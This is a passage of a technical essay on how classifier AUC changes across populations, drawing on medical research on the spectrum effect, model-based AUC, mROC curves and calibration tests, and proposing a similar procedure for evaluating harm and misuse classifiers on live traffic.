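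*Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* gives a small example that, put in terms of harm, has three topics, each with one harmful and one harmless prompt. In the first and third topics, the harmful prompt scores 0.5 and the harmless one 0.1. In the second, the harmful prompt scores 0.2 and the harmless one 0.3. The AUCs within the topics are 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.67, but the overall AUC is 0.89 because eight of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt are in the right order. If retraining changes the scores in the second topic to 0.7 for the harmful prompt and 0.6 for the harmless one, that topic's AUC rises from 0 to 1. But the overall AUC falls to 0.78, because the topic's harmless prompt now outscores the harmful prompts in both other topics. Separate AUCs for weapons, malware and fraud are therefore not enough to work out the AUC on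 mixed traffic.

The same paper also measures pair AUCs for a model that predicts loan defaults, using real data. Each loan has a grade from A to G, with A the safest. The model almost never ranks a defaulted grade A loan above a repaid grade G loan, so that pair AUC is close to zero, but such pairs are only 1% of all pairs in this test set. Pairs of a defaulted and a repaid grade C loan make up 9%, and with an AUC of 0.56 they contain about four times as many ranking errors. If defaults among grade A loans became common, the pairs of defaulted A and repaid G loans could quickly account for more errors than the grade C pairs.

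The paper recommends looking for segments where performance varies, because shifts are hard to predict, and then asking someone who knows the business whether the weak segments are likely to grow. For a harm classifier, that person might be a sales manager who knows that a biotechnology company is about to sign up.

### How medicine found the spectrum effect

Doctors ran into this problem with a blood test for cancer. In *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett describe how researchers measured carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein in the blood, in 36 people with known advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and found raised levels in 35 of them. Levels were much lower in healthy people and in people with various other conditions, so the test looked promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. Accuracy dropped sharply in later studies, which included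 patients with earlier-stage cancers and patients with other cancers or gastrointestinal disorders. Doctors stopped using CEA for diagnosis but kept using it to monitor patients already known to have the disease.

Ransohoff and Feinstein explained in 1978 that a study that includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease may misrepresent how the test performs in practice. Other researchers later called this "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because the variation between groups of patients is real and not just an error in a study.

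According to *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013), a study usually overestimates sensitivity (the TPR) if its cases come from the "sickest of the sick", and specificity (one minus the FPR) if its controls come from the "wellest of the well". Both often happen in case-control studies, where researchers recruit the sick and the healthy separately.

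Their example of hard controls is a blood test for acute heart failure. Of 842 emergency patients who were short of breath for some other reason, 72 had a chronic heart problem that also tends to raise the test value. The specificity was 76% with those 72 included and would have been about 82% without them. They made up 9% of the controls but accounted for about 30% of the false positives. These patients are comparable to legitimate questions about pathogens. A study that left them out would have overstated how well the test works in an emergency department.

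### Why clear cases flatter a test

In 1997, Brenner and Gefeller modeled the effect with a continuous trait that defines the disease, and Usher-Smith and colleagues used a similar model in their simulations. Each person has a true value, such as fasting blood glucose, and counts as sick if it is 7 or more. The test measures this value with some error. A small error makes no difference for someone whose true value is 12, but if the true value is 7.1, the measurement will fall below 7 almost half the time. Mistakes therefore cluster around the cut-off, and the test's TPR depends on what share of sick people are close to it.

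In the first scenario, X has a normal distribution, and the simulation changes prevalence by moving the whole distribution up or down. Moving it down leaves fewer sick people, and those who remain are mostly just above the cut-off, so sensitivity falls. Healthy people are further below the cut-off, so specificity rises. Both rates varied by about 30% across the simulated range.

In the second scenario, the distribution has two separate humps, one of mostly healthy people and one of mostly sick people, with few in between. Prevalence was 20% in both scenarios, but sensitivity and specificity were 98% and 99% in the second, compared with 85% and 95% in the first, because fewer people were near the cut-off. A distribution like this can arise when researchers find their cases in a hospital and their controls in the community.

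Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the two scenarios with a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. In one published study, the cases are 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic, and the controls are 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic of the same hospital. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the other study, which tests the general population, 10% of people have a bacterial infection, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%.

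At a prevalence of 10%, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures but only 50% by the second's. The doctor has used the right prevalence both times, so correcting for prevalence does not remove the difference. A different threshold could not explain it either. Along a single ROC curve, the TPR never falls as the FPR rises, but the second study has a lower TPR and a higher FPR than the first, so its result must lie on a different curve.

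Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods*, simulated a rapid cholesterol test with nearly the same measurement error in two samples. The first had 238 people with widely spread cholesterol values, including healthy volunteers and patients from a specialist clinic. The second had 987 people from general practice, many of them close to the cut-off for high cholesterol. The AUC was 0.99 in the first sample and 0.89 in the second. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, the health authority withdrew the test and searched for a technical fault that did not exist.

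One proposal is to report accuracy separately for each range of cholesterol values. Graphs of these results were almost identical for the two samples. Anyone who knows the distribution of values in a new clinic can use the graph to estimate overall accuracy there. Measuring a harm classifier by stratum and then reweighting the results follows the same strategy.

These simulations are consistent with the earlier proof that rarity alone leaves the ROC curve unchanged, because moving the distribution of X changes both the prevalence and which values occur among the sick and among the healthy. The sick-or-healthy label, like a policy label on prompts, depends on a cutoff on a continuous scale. If operators label prompts by how much dangerous detail they request, a general move towards milder requests would make harm rarer and leave a larger share of the remaining harmful prompts near the cutoff.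 But people who seek forbidden help may not follow the same trend as everyone else, so live traffic may not show the medical pattern of lower sensitivity and higher specificity at low prevalence.

### How large is the effect in real data?

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence, and specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose. In a larger, more recent collection of 6,909 diagnostic studies from Cochrane reviews, sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common. Prevalence is probably a proxy for the kinds of patient in each study, because a change in prevalence alone can't alter sensitivity or specificity.

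Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, found that a test's sensitivity differed greatly between two groups with almost the same prevalence of infection. They examined patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. A DNA test found the infection in 98% of the Portuguese patients and 93% of the Mozambican ones. The same pathologists examined stomach tissue from both groups under a microscope and detected 100 of the 104 Portuguese infections (96%) but only 63 of the 95 Mozambican ones (66%).

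The likely reason is that the bacteria were sparser in Mozambique. Among the infections that both methods detected, 21% were mild in Mozambique, compared with 5% in Portugal. The true gap may be wider, because the pathologists could not grade the infections they missed. The groups also differed in other ways, including the proportion of men, so bacterial density may not be the whole explanation.

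Human readers can add to the differences between settings when they know a case's history. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analyzed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. Sensitivity and specificity were 70% and 94% among women who came for routine screening, but 93% and 60% among women referred after an abnormal smear. These pathologists knew the clinical history. When pathologists read the slides without it, the figures were 75% and 92% for screening and 89% and 77% for referrals, so the gap in specificity shrank from 34 points to 15. The people who label a harm classifier's test set can likewise become more suspicious because of where a prompt came from, but the source can't affect the score of a classifier with fixed weights unless its input contains that information.

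The remaining gap may reflect different points on the same ROC curve. The TPR and the FPR were both higher among the referred women, as happens when an operator lowers the threshold on a single curve. If the pathologists' suspicion followed a normal distribution with equal variance in each class, the blind readings would correspond to AUCs of 0.93 for screening and 0.92 for referrals. A change in case mix can thus raise the scores of both classes together, which increases the TPR and the FPR at a fixed threshold but hardly affects the AUC.

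*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, in which case-control designs, which recruit cases and controls separately, overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold on average. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. If the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, a threefold overestimate would make both appear to be about 90%. The hypothetical test for bacterial infection is far more extreme than the average, with an odds ratio that differs 35-fold between the two studies. The radiology paper warns that validating medical AI on separately recruited cases and controls can inflate its performance in the same way.

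Many harm benchmarks have a case-control design, including the one in *When Benchmarks Lie*, where most datasets contain only malicious or only benign samples. If the attacks come from a collection of blatant requests and the harmless prompts come from everyday chat, the benchmark resembles the study that compared an ear, nose and throat clinic with an orthopaedic one. Leaving out the cases that annotators disagree on would probably make the benchmark even easier. Kohn and colleagues describe a parallel in ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. Two studies that may have excluded unclear scans found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study, which took patients consecutively and required a verdict on every scan, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

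Kohn and colleagues add that a biased study can still be informative if we know the direction of the bias. When a study's design should make a test look better than it is and the results are still poor, the test is unlikely to do well in practice. For harm classifiers, this follows from the formula for the AUC. If a benchmark contains only the easiest pair of strata, such as blatant attacks and everyday chat, no other mix of the strata can give a higher AUC unless the prompts within them change. A classifier with an AUC of only 0.85 on that benchmark will therefore have an AUC of at most 0.85 on traffic that also includes veiled requests and sensitive questions, under the same condition.

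## How do medical researchers separate a changed population from a failing model?

The average over pairs of strata is useful when an evaluator has already sorted the cases into kinds and knows how well the classifier separates each pair. Medical researchers often have only a model that gives each patient a probability of illness and a new group of patients in which its AUC has changed. Since 2010 they have used the model's probabilities to calculate the AUC it would have in the new group if those probabilities were right. If the observed AUC is close to that figure, the change probably comes from the patients. A large gap suggests that the probabilities are wrong for the new group.

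In an external validation, researchers test a model on patients from outside the original study. The development sample is the group of patients whose data were used to build the model.

### Simulating outcomes from the model's predictions

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, distinguished two reasons why a model may perform differently in new patients. Its regression coefficients, the weights it gives to characteristics such as age, may be wrong for them. The new patients may also have a different mix of characteristics, which makes them easier or harder to tell apart even when the coefficients are right. To separate the two effects, they proposed benchmark values to compare with the observed AUC.

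One benchmark is the model-based AUC, which is the AUC a model would have in the new patients if its predictions were correct. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes how to calculate it. The researcher calculates each new patient's predicted risk, then replaces the real outcomes with simulated ones, so that a patient with a predicted risk of 20% falls ill in about 20% of the draws. The resulting AUC is stable with at least 100 draws per patient.

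The other benchmark is the refitted AUC. The researcher re-estimates the model's coefficients from the new patients' real outcomes and calculates the AUC of the refitted model. This is roughly the highest AUC that the same characteristics can give in the new group.

An invented example shows how the figures fit together. A clinic has 300 patients in three groups of 100:

| Predicted risk | Ill if the model is right | Actually ill |
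|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 30 |
| 70% | 70 | 50 |

If the model is right, 100 patients are ill and 200 are well, which makes 20,000 pairs of one ill and one well patient. An ill patient earns one point for each well patient they outscore and half a point for each tie. Each of the 70 ill patients in the high-risk group outscores 170 well patients and ties with 30, for 185 points. Each of the 20 ill patients in the middle group earns 130 points, and each of the 10 in the low-risk group earns 45. The total is 16,000 points out of a possible 20,000, so the model-based AUC is 0.80. The same count with the real outcomes gives an observed AUC of 0.65.

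Suppose the model had an AUC of 0.85 in its development sample. The drop from 0.85 to 0.80 is due to case mix, because the 0.80 was calculated without any outcomes from the new clinic. The further drop to 0.65 is due to the model, because the 0.80 and the 0.65 describe the same 300 patients.

Refitting would change the three risks to 20%, 30% and 50%, but the groups would stay in the same order, so the AUC would still be 0.65. If the middle group had turned out sicker than the high-risk group, refitting could have swapped their order and raised the AUC.

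### How different are the new patients?

A good result in patients nearly identical to those used to develop a model is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) therefore proposes that researchers first measure how much the development and validation samples differ. If the samples differ, the validation tests whether the model is transportable to another population, but if they are alike, it tests only whether the result is reproducible.

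Medical researchers have proposed two measures of how much the development and validation samples differ. The first uses a membership model, a logistic regression that predicts which of the two samples a patient belongs to. Its inputs include at least the original model's predictors and the outcome. If its AUC is near 0.5, the model can't distinguish the samples, so they are similar on those variables. A higher AUC means the samples differ more.

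The other measure uses the linear predictor, the weighted sum that a logistic regression converts into a probability. Debray and colleagues built a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. Its linear predictor starts at −5.02 and rises by 2.43 for an abnormal D-dimer blood test, by 1.15 if one calf is at least 3 cm larger than the other, and by 0.67 if the leg has no injury. The model includes five other items. A woman with those three findings and no others has a linear predictor of −0.77, which gives a 32% risk. With a normal blood test, her risk would be 4%.

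The standard deviation of the linear predictor measures how much patients vary in predicted risk, and a larger one usually means a higher AUC. The mean of the linear predictor reflects the model's predicted frequency of the disease.

Debray and colleagues tested the thrombosis model on three other samples:

| Sample | Patients | With thrombosis | AUC of membership model | AUC of thrombosis model |
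|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | | 0.79 |
| Validation 1, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Validation 2, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Validation 3, secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The model had its lowest AUC in validation 1, the sample most like the development sample. The linear predictor had almost the same spread in both (1.47 in validation 1 and 1.45 in development), so Debray and colleagues treat this validation as a test of reproducibility. The predicted risks were too high throughout. The actual odds of thrombosis were about 0.6 times the predicted odds, and lowering the model's intercept would correct most of the error.

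In the other two validations the linear predictor was more spread out, so we would expect a higher AUC, but the spread alone doesn't show how much higher. To tell whether the AUC of 0.85 in validation 3 was as high as it should have been, we would need the model-based AUC, which Debray and colleagues mention as a possible addition but did not report. Despite the high AUC, the model underestimated the odds of thrombosis by almost half in that sample.

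Debray and colleagues suspect that the model was missing important predictors in validation 3. A membership model can't detect differences in variables that nobody recorded. Fitting one also requires data on individual patients from the development sample, which other research groups often can't get, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish at least the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor.

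### From simulation to a formula

Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016), in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, replaced the simulation with a formula. If the predictions are right, patient i falls ill and patient j stays well with probability pᵢ(1 − pⱼ), where p is the predicted risk. The model-based AUC is the share of this total probability that belongs to pairs in the right order:

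model-based AUC = Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) · [pᵢ > pⱼ] / Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ).

The sums run over all pairs of patients. The square bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds, 1/2 if there is a tie, and 0 otherwise. The formula is the previous section's average over pairs of strata, with each patient as a separate stratum and predicted risks in place of known outcomes.

For a large sample, the formula simplifies to

model-based AUC = ½ + D / (4m(1 − m)),

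where m is the mean predicted risk and D is the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen patients. At the invented clinic, m is 1/3 and D is 0.267, which gives 0.80 again. Stern's formula, from the section on prevalence, is the special case in which risks are spread evenly over a range.

The same research group also defined a recalibrated version. To use it, a researcher fits a line that relates the log-odds of the outcome in the new patients to the model's linear predictor. A slope below 1 means that risk rises less steeply than the model assumes. Putting the corrected risks into the formula gives an AUC that reflects both the case mix and the overall accuracy of the coefficients.

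Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, applied the model-based AUC and its recalibrated version to a model that predicts death after traumatic brain injury. They fitted the model to 1,716 patients in 19 European hospitals, where its expected AUC was 0.85. For 3,135 patients in 36 hospitals outside Europe, the model-based AUC was 0.83 and the recalibrated version was 0.78. By this calculation, case mix accounted for 0.02 of the fall in AUC and the model's errors for 0.05.

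The recalibrated version can also be steadier than an ordinary AUC in small samples. In simulations of hospitals with 200 patients each, the typical error was 0.028 for the recalibrated version and 0.047 for the ordinary AUC. The recalibrated version is steadier because it uses data from all hospitals to estimate each hospital's slope. But this also pulls estimates for unusually good or bad hospitals towards the average, and those may be the hospitals that matter most.

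### The model-based ROC curve

A single area can hide differences between two curves, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues extended the idea to the whole ROC curve. An ordinary ROC curve needs F₁ and F₀, the score distributions of the ill and the well. Their model-based ROC curve, or mROC, replaces these with distributions that anyone can calculate without knowing who is ill:

F̄₁(s) = Σ pᵢ · [pᵢ ≤ s] / Σ pᵢ

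F̄₀(s) = Σ (1 − pᵢ) · [pᵢ ≤ s] / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

Each patient counts as partly ill and partly healthy, so someone with a predicted risk of 70% adds 0.7 of a patient to the ill group and 0.3 to the healthy group. The usual ROC formula then gives the model-based curve, mROC(t) = 1 − F̄₁(F̄₀⁻¹(1 − t)), and the area under it equals the model-based AUC.

At the invented clinic, a threshold that flags only the high-risk group gives an expected TPR of 70/100 and an expected FPR of 30/200, so the mROC passes through (0.15, 0.70). With the observed outcomes, the same threshold gives an FPR of 0.25 and a TPR of 0.50, a point well below the mROC.

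When the model is calibrated in the new population, the two curves coincide. Calibration means that 70% of the patients with a predicted risk of 70% are ill, and the same holds for every other predicted risk. The weights therefore put the right number of ill and well patients at each score, so F̄₁ equals F₁ and F̄₀ equals F₀. In a finite sample, the curves differ a little by chance.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate this with one predictor X, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the development population. The true risk there is 1/(1 + e^(−X)), and the model gives exactly that. They then apply the model to four new populations:

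| New population | Standard deviation of X | True log odds | Observed AUC | Does the mROC match the ROC curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | X | 0.740 | Yes |
| Patients more alike | 0.5 | X | 0.641 | Yes |
| Weaker association | 1 | X/2 | 0.641 | No, the mROC stays where it was |
| Both changes | 0.5 | X/2 | 0.584 | No, the mROC falls too, but less far |

The AUC is 0.641 both when the patients are more alike and when the association is weaker, because each change halves the spread of the true log odds. The model's predicted risks are still correct for every patient in the first case, but they are too extreme in the second, where a patient with a predicted risk of 88% (X = 2) has a true risk of 73%. The mROC depends only on the predicted risks, whose spread shrinks only when the patients become more alike.

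### Why matching curves don't prove calibration

Two matching curves do not prove that the model is calibrated, because a ROC curve contains no information about prevalence.

Suppose a disease affects 30% of patients at a city clinic and 10% at a rural one, and the model has the same ROC curve at both. Its predicted risks are calibrated at the city clinic, and the rural patients get the same distribution of predicted risks. The mROC depends only on those risks, so it is also the same at both clinics. Calibration makes the mROC match the ROC curve at the city clinic, so the two curves also match at the rural clinic, even though the model predicts three times as many rural cases as there are.

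Sadatsafavi and colleagues prove that one extra condition, mean calibration, closes this gap. It requires the average predicted risk to equal the share of patients who are ill. At any point on a ROC curve, the number of patients flagged is TPR × (number ill) + FPR × (number well). If the predicted and observed totals of ill patients agree, a point that lies on both curves corresponds to the same number of flagged patients on each, and so to the same threshold. The predicted number of ill patients above that threshold then equals the real number. Since this is true at every threshold, it is also true between any two neighboring thresholds, so the predictions are right at each level of risk.

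Errors in the average predicted risk are common in practice. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) describes a model that predicts radiation pneumonitis, a lung inflammation that radiotherapy can cause. The model had an AUC of 0.708 in its development sample and 0.718 in 100 new patients, with a calibration slope close to 1. But the odds of inflammation in the new patients were only about a third of what the model predicted, an error the AUC could not reveal because it measures only how well the model ranks patients.

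### A test with two statistics

The proof leads to a statistical test with one statistic for each condition. For n patients with outcomes Yᵢ (1 for ill, 0 for well),

A = |Σ (Yᵢ − pᵢ)| / n

B = ∫ |ROC(t) − mROC(t)| dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

A is the gap between the observed and the predicted share of ill patients. B is the total area between the two curves. It counts gaps in either direction, so it can detect a difference between curves that cross but have the same AUC.

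Neither statistic will be exactly zero in a real sample, so the researcher needs to know how large each could be by chance. The researcher simulates outcomes from the predicted risks many times, as in the original method, and calculates A and B each time. The p-value of A is the share of simulations in which A is larger than in the real data, and the p-value of B is calculated the same way. The researcher then combines the two p-values into one statistic, −2(log p_A + log p_B), with a correction because both come from the same patients.

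Older calibration tests have known weaknesses. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, and its result can depend on how the researcher draws the groups. A likelihood ratio test checks only for an error in the average or in the overall slope. Sadatsafavi and colleagues simulated 45 combinations of distortion and sample size, and the combined test generally detected miscalibration at least as often as either older test. With 1,000 patients and an S-shaped distortion that left the overall slope nearly unchanged, the combined test detected the miscalibration in more than 99% of runs, compared with 22% for the likelihood ratio test.

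The two statistics also have to be used together. When the distortion multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, up to about 1.65, the ROC and mROC curves stayed very close, which left little for B to detect, but A detected the distortion. When predictions were too high for some patients and too low for others by equal amounts, only B detected the problem because the average was still right.

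### Two outcomes in chronic lung disease

Sadatsafavi and colleagues then used the method on patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term disease of the airways with periodic flare-ups. They developed two logistic regression models on 1,074 patients from the MACRO clinical trial and tested them on 832 patients from another trial, STATCOPE. One model predicted any flare-up within six months, and the other predicted severe flare-ups.

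Half of the patients in the development trial had been in hospital before and 74% used a long-acting beta agonist (a drug that opens the airways), compared with 31% and 43% in the validation trial. These differences could easily have explained a lower AUC.

When the outcome was any flare-up, the AUC fell in the new patients because the model's predictions were inaccurate. The mROC curve for these patients lay very close to the development curve, so the new case mix should hardly have affected discrimination, but the observed curve was lower than both. A, B and the combined test all gave p-values below 0.001, and the model generally overestimated the risk.

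For severe flare-ups, the AUC was 0.69 in both trials and the model-based AUC was 0.707. The p-values were 0.070 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.20 for the combined test, so the researchers found no evidence against calibration.

That second verdict is weaker than it may sound. The model predicted an average risk of about 10.7%, but only 73 of the 832 validation patients (8.8%) had a severe flare-up. It therefore overpredicted severe flare-ups by about a fifth, and the sample was too small to rule out chance. The calibration plot also showed a discrepancy in the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risks, whom doctors would most want to treat.

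### When an unchanged AUC hides a worse model

Nieboer and colleagues show that a model can get worse while its AUC stays the same. They simulated a model with a single predictor and an AUC of 0.92 in the development population, then tested it in two kinds of new population.

In one scenario, the patients were more varied (a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1), but the predictor had a weaker effect (a coefficient of 2 instead of 3). The AUC was still 0.92 because the two changes canceled exactly, so the true log odds had the same spread as before (1.5 × 2 = 1 × 3). The model-based AUC, which is the AUC expected if the model's coefficients were correct for these patients, was 0.96.

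In the other case, the patients were less varied (a standard deviation of 0.75) and the model's coefficient was still correct. The AUC fell to 0.88 and the model-based AUC was 0.88 to 0.89, so the drop came from the change in patients, not from a fault in the model.

Nieboer and colleagues compared these results with those of a permutation test that Wang and Lee proposed in 2015. That test shuffles patients between the two samples, refits the model each time and checks whether the real AUC is unusually low. It flagged the AUC as too low in only 1% to 3% of runs when the coefficient was wrong, but in 18% to 39% of runs when the model was right and the patients were only more alike. These false alarms became more frequent with larger samples.

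They also developed a model of death within six months of a traumatic brain injury from three characteristics: age, a motor score and the reaction of the pupils to light. It had an AUC of 0.71 in its development sample and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Five of the 14 show how differently the benchmarks can fall:

| Study | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
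| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, the AUC fell because the patients were more alike. In HIT I, it was slightly higher than in the development sample, but the patients were so varied that it should have been 0.77. Refitting the coefficients would have raised it to 0.79. In SAP, refitting also recovers the whole shortfall.

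In PHARMOS, refitting recovers only 0.02 of the 0.06 shortfall, so the three characteristics seem to predict survival less well in that study than in the development sample, whatever weights a model gives them. In APOE, they predict survival much more strongly than the model assumes.

The permutation test detected no problem in ten of the 14 validations. In eight of those ten, Nieboer and colleagues found that incorrect coefficients had a substantial effect, and they conclude that the model was not transportable to these settings. That conclusion seems harsh for five of the eight, including APOE, because the observed AUC was higher than the model-based one. The predicted risks were wrong and too cautious, but the model ranked patients better than its predictions implied.

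### Reading the comparison backwards

Even specialists can easily get the logic of the benchmarks backwards. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, tested a model of recovery after a burst brain aneurysm on 14 studies in turn. For each study, they fitted the model to the other 13 and calculated the observed and model-based AUC. They attribute the difference between the two to case mix. But both figures describe the same patients, so a difference in case mix can't explain it. The effect of case mix is the change in model-based AUC from development to validation, as van Klaveren and colleagues had defined it.

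In one trial, IMASH, the observed AUC was 0.52, hardly better than chance. The model-based AUC was 0.78, about the same as the 0.77 at development. The patients were therefore varied enough for the model to do well, but it failed. The calibration slope was 0.10, which means that the log odds of a poor outcome rose only a tenth as steeply as predicted. De Winkel and colleagues mistakenly attributed the decline in AUC to case mix.

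In another trial, IHAST, the observed AUC was 0.71 and the model-based AUC was 0.68. This trial included only patients who were in relatively good condition on admission, so their risks were more alike and a lower AUC was expected. The model did slightly better than expected, which De Winkel and colleagues attribute to miscalibration.

Small samples are weak evidence for or against a failing model. The Leeds study in the same collection had only 117 patients. Its observed AUC was 0.66 and its model-based AUC was 0.76, but the 95% confidence interval for the observed AUC ran from 0.52 to 0.79. That interval includes 0.76, so the gap could be due to chance. De Winkel and colleagues' main warning is that a model's apparent quality depends heavily on which single study researchers use to validate it, and this warning doesn't depend on how they interpreted the benchmarks.

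### Limits of the split

How much of a fall in AUC we attribute to the patients and how much to the model depends on which change we calculate first. In the four-population example, the AUC falls by 0.156 when the patients become more alike and the association weakens. The model-based AUC accounts for case mix first, which attributes 0.099 of the fall to the patients (0.740 to 0.641) and the remaining 0.057 to the model. If we instead weaken the association first, among the original patients, the AUC also falls from 0.740 to 0.641, so we attribute 0.099 to the model and 0.057 to the patients. Both calculations are correct, but they give different shares because the changes interact, so a statement such as "two thirds of the decline is due to case mix" is true only for one order.

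The method also assumes that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk as before, as in a covariate shift. A pure prevalence shift breaks that assumption, so the calibration test would count it as a model failure even though the ROC curve has not moved. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues instead standardize the validation sample to a target population.

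For scores from other kinds of classifier, the most important limitation of the mROC is that it can change when the scores are distorted in ways that leave the ranking intact. Sadatsafavi and colleagues consider a population with true risks spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that predicts these risks correctly has an AUC of 0.833. Replacing the predictions with their squares or square roots leaves the ROC curve unchanged, as with the squared scores in the first section. But the model-based AUC becomes 0.875 for the squares and 0.80 for the square roots. With squared risks, the observed AUC is therefore 0.042 lower than the model-based AUC, although no model could rank these patients better. With square roots, it is 0.033 higher, so the model seems to perform better than expected.

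The refitted AUC can't distinguish a weakened predictor from a score that was always too extreme. It equals the observed AUC when a monotone distortion is the only fault, but it also did so at the invented clinic and in Nieboer and colleagues' simulation, where the predictor had a weaker effect than before. In each case, the scores are too extreme for the new patients but rank them as well as possible. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know whether the scores were calibrated in the development population. A logistic regression usually is, at least on average, in the data used to fit it. For any other score, a researcher can also calculate the model-based AUC on the development sample. If it already differs from the observed AUC there, some of the gap in the new population existed before the patients changed.

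## Does that separation work for harm and misuse classifiers?

The separation works for harm and misuse classifiers, but it needs two extra steps and a more cautious reading of the result. A harm classifier's scores are often far from probabilities, unlike the risks from a logistic regression, and harm is usually much rarer in live traffic than on a benchmark.

The procedure below applies the medical method to harm classifiers. This is not an established practice, and a search of arXiv found no study that has tried it.

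### The procedure

1. Turn the scores into probabilities on the benchmark. The evaluator fits an increasing curve that gives, for each score, the share of benchmark cases with that score that are harmful. This leaves the AUC unchanged. As a check, the model-based AUC on the benchmark should now equal the observed one.
2. Correct for the prevalence in deployment. The evaluator multiplies every deployment case's odds of harm by one common factor, chosen so that the average probability equals the share of deployment cases that are harmful.
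3. Compute the model-based AUC from these corrected probabilities. This requires no labels for individual deployment cases.
4. Label a random sample of deployment cases, compute the ordinary AUC and compare the two.

As in the medical method, the change from the benchmark AUC to the model-based AUC is the effect of case mix. The rest of the change in AUC comes from a different relationship between score and harm.

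The second step has a medical precedent. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) estimates how well a model would perform in a target population where patients' characteristics are known but their outcomes are not. The basic method assumes that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in every population. The paper relaxes this assumption by letting the odds of the outcome differ between populations by a constant factor, which can be calculated if the prevalence in the target population is known.

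### An example with three scores

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives every prompt a score of 0.02, 0.2 or 0.8. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts at each score, of which 20, 200 and 800 are harmful. The prevalence is 34%, and comparing the scores of every pair of harmful and harmless prompts gives an AUC of 0.886.

In live traffic, 90% of prompts score 0.02, 8% score 0.2 and 2% score 0.8. The evaluator labels 10,000 of them:

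| Score | Prompts | Harmful if the scores are right | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 180 | 265 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 160 | 135 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 100 |

Each column of harmful prompts adds up to 500, so the average score already matches the 5% prevalence and the factor in the second step is 1.

If the scores are right, counting pairs gives a model-based AUC of 0.794. This is lower than the benchmark AUC because 36% of the harmful prompts now have the lowest score, compared with 2% before. A small fraction of the prompts with that score are harmful, but 9,000 prompts have it.

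The actual labels give an AUC of 0.70. By this method, case mix accounts for 0.092 of the total fall of 0.186, and a changed link between score and harm accounts for the other 0.094. The changed link is visible in the table, where only half of the prompts that score 0.8 are harmful, instead of four fifths. With 500 harmful prompts, the standard error of the observed AUC is about 0.01, so chance can't explain the 0.094 gap. With only 20, the standard error would be about 0.06, and chance could explain it.

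### The prevalence trap

Now suppose that only the prevalence changes. The 1,020 harmful benchmark prompts stay as they are, and harmless prompts become 51 times as common at every score. The prevalence falls from 34% to exactly 1%:

| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful if the scores are right | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 49,980 | 1,000 | 0.0004 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40,800 | 8,200 | 0.005 |
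| 0.8 | 800 | 10,200 | 8,800 | 0.073 |

The true AUC is still 0.886, since the scores have the same distribution within each class. But an evaluator who skips the second step gets a model-based AUC of 0.853. They would conclude that a harder case mix lowered the AUC by 0.033 and that a stronger link between score and harm raised it by the same amount, though neither happened.

The uncorrected scores predict 18,000 harmful prompts when there are only 1,020, which is a clear warning sign. Dividing all the odds by 51 gives the corrected scores in the last column, which match the true share of harmful prompts at each score. The model-based AUC is then 0.886, and both false effects disappear.

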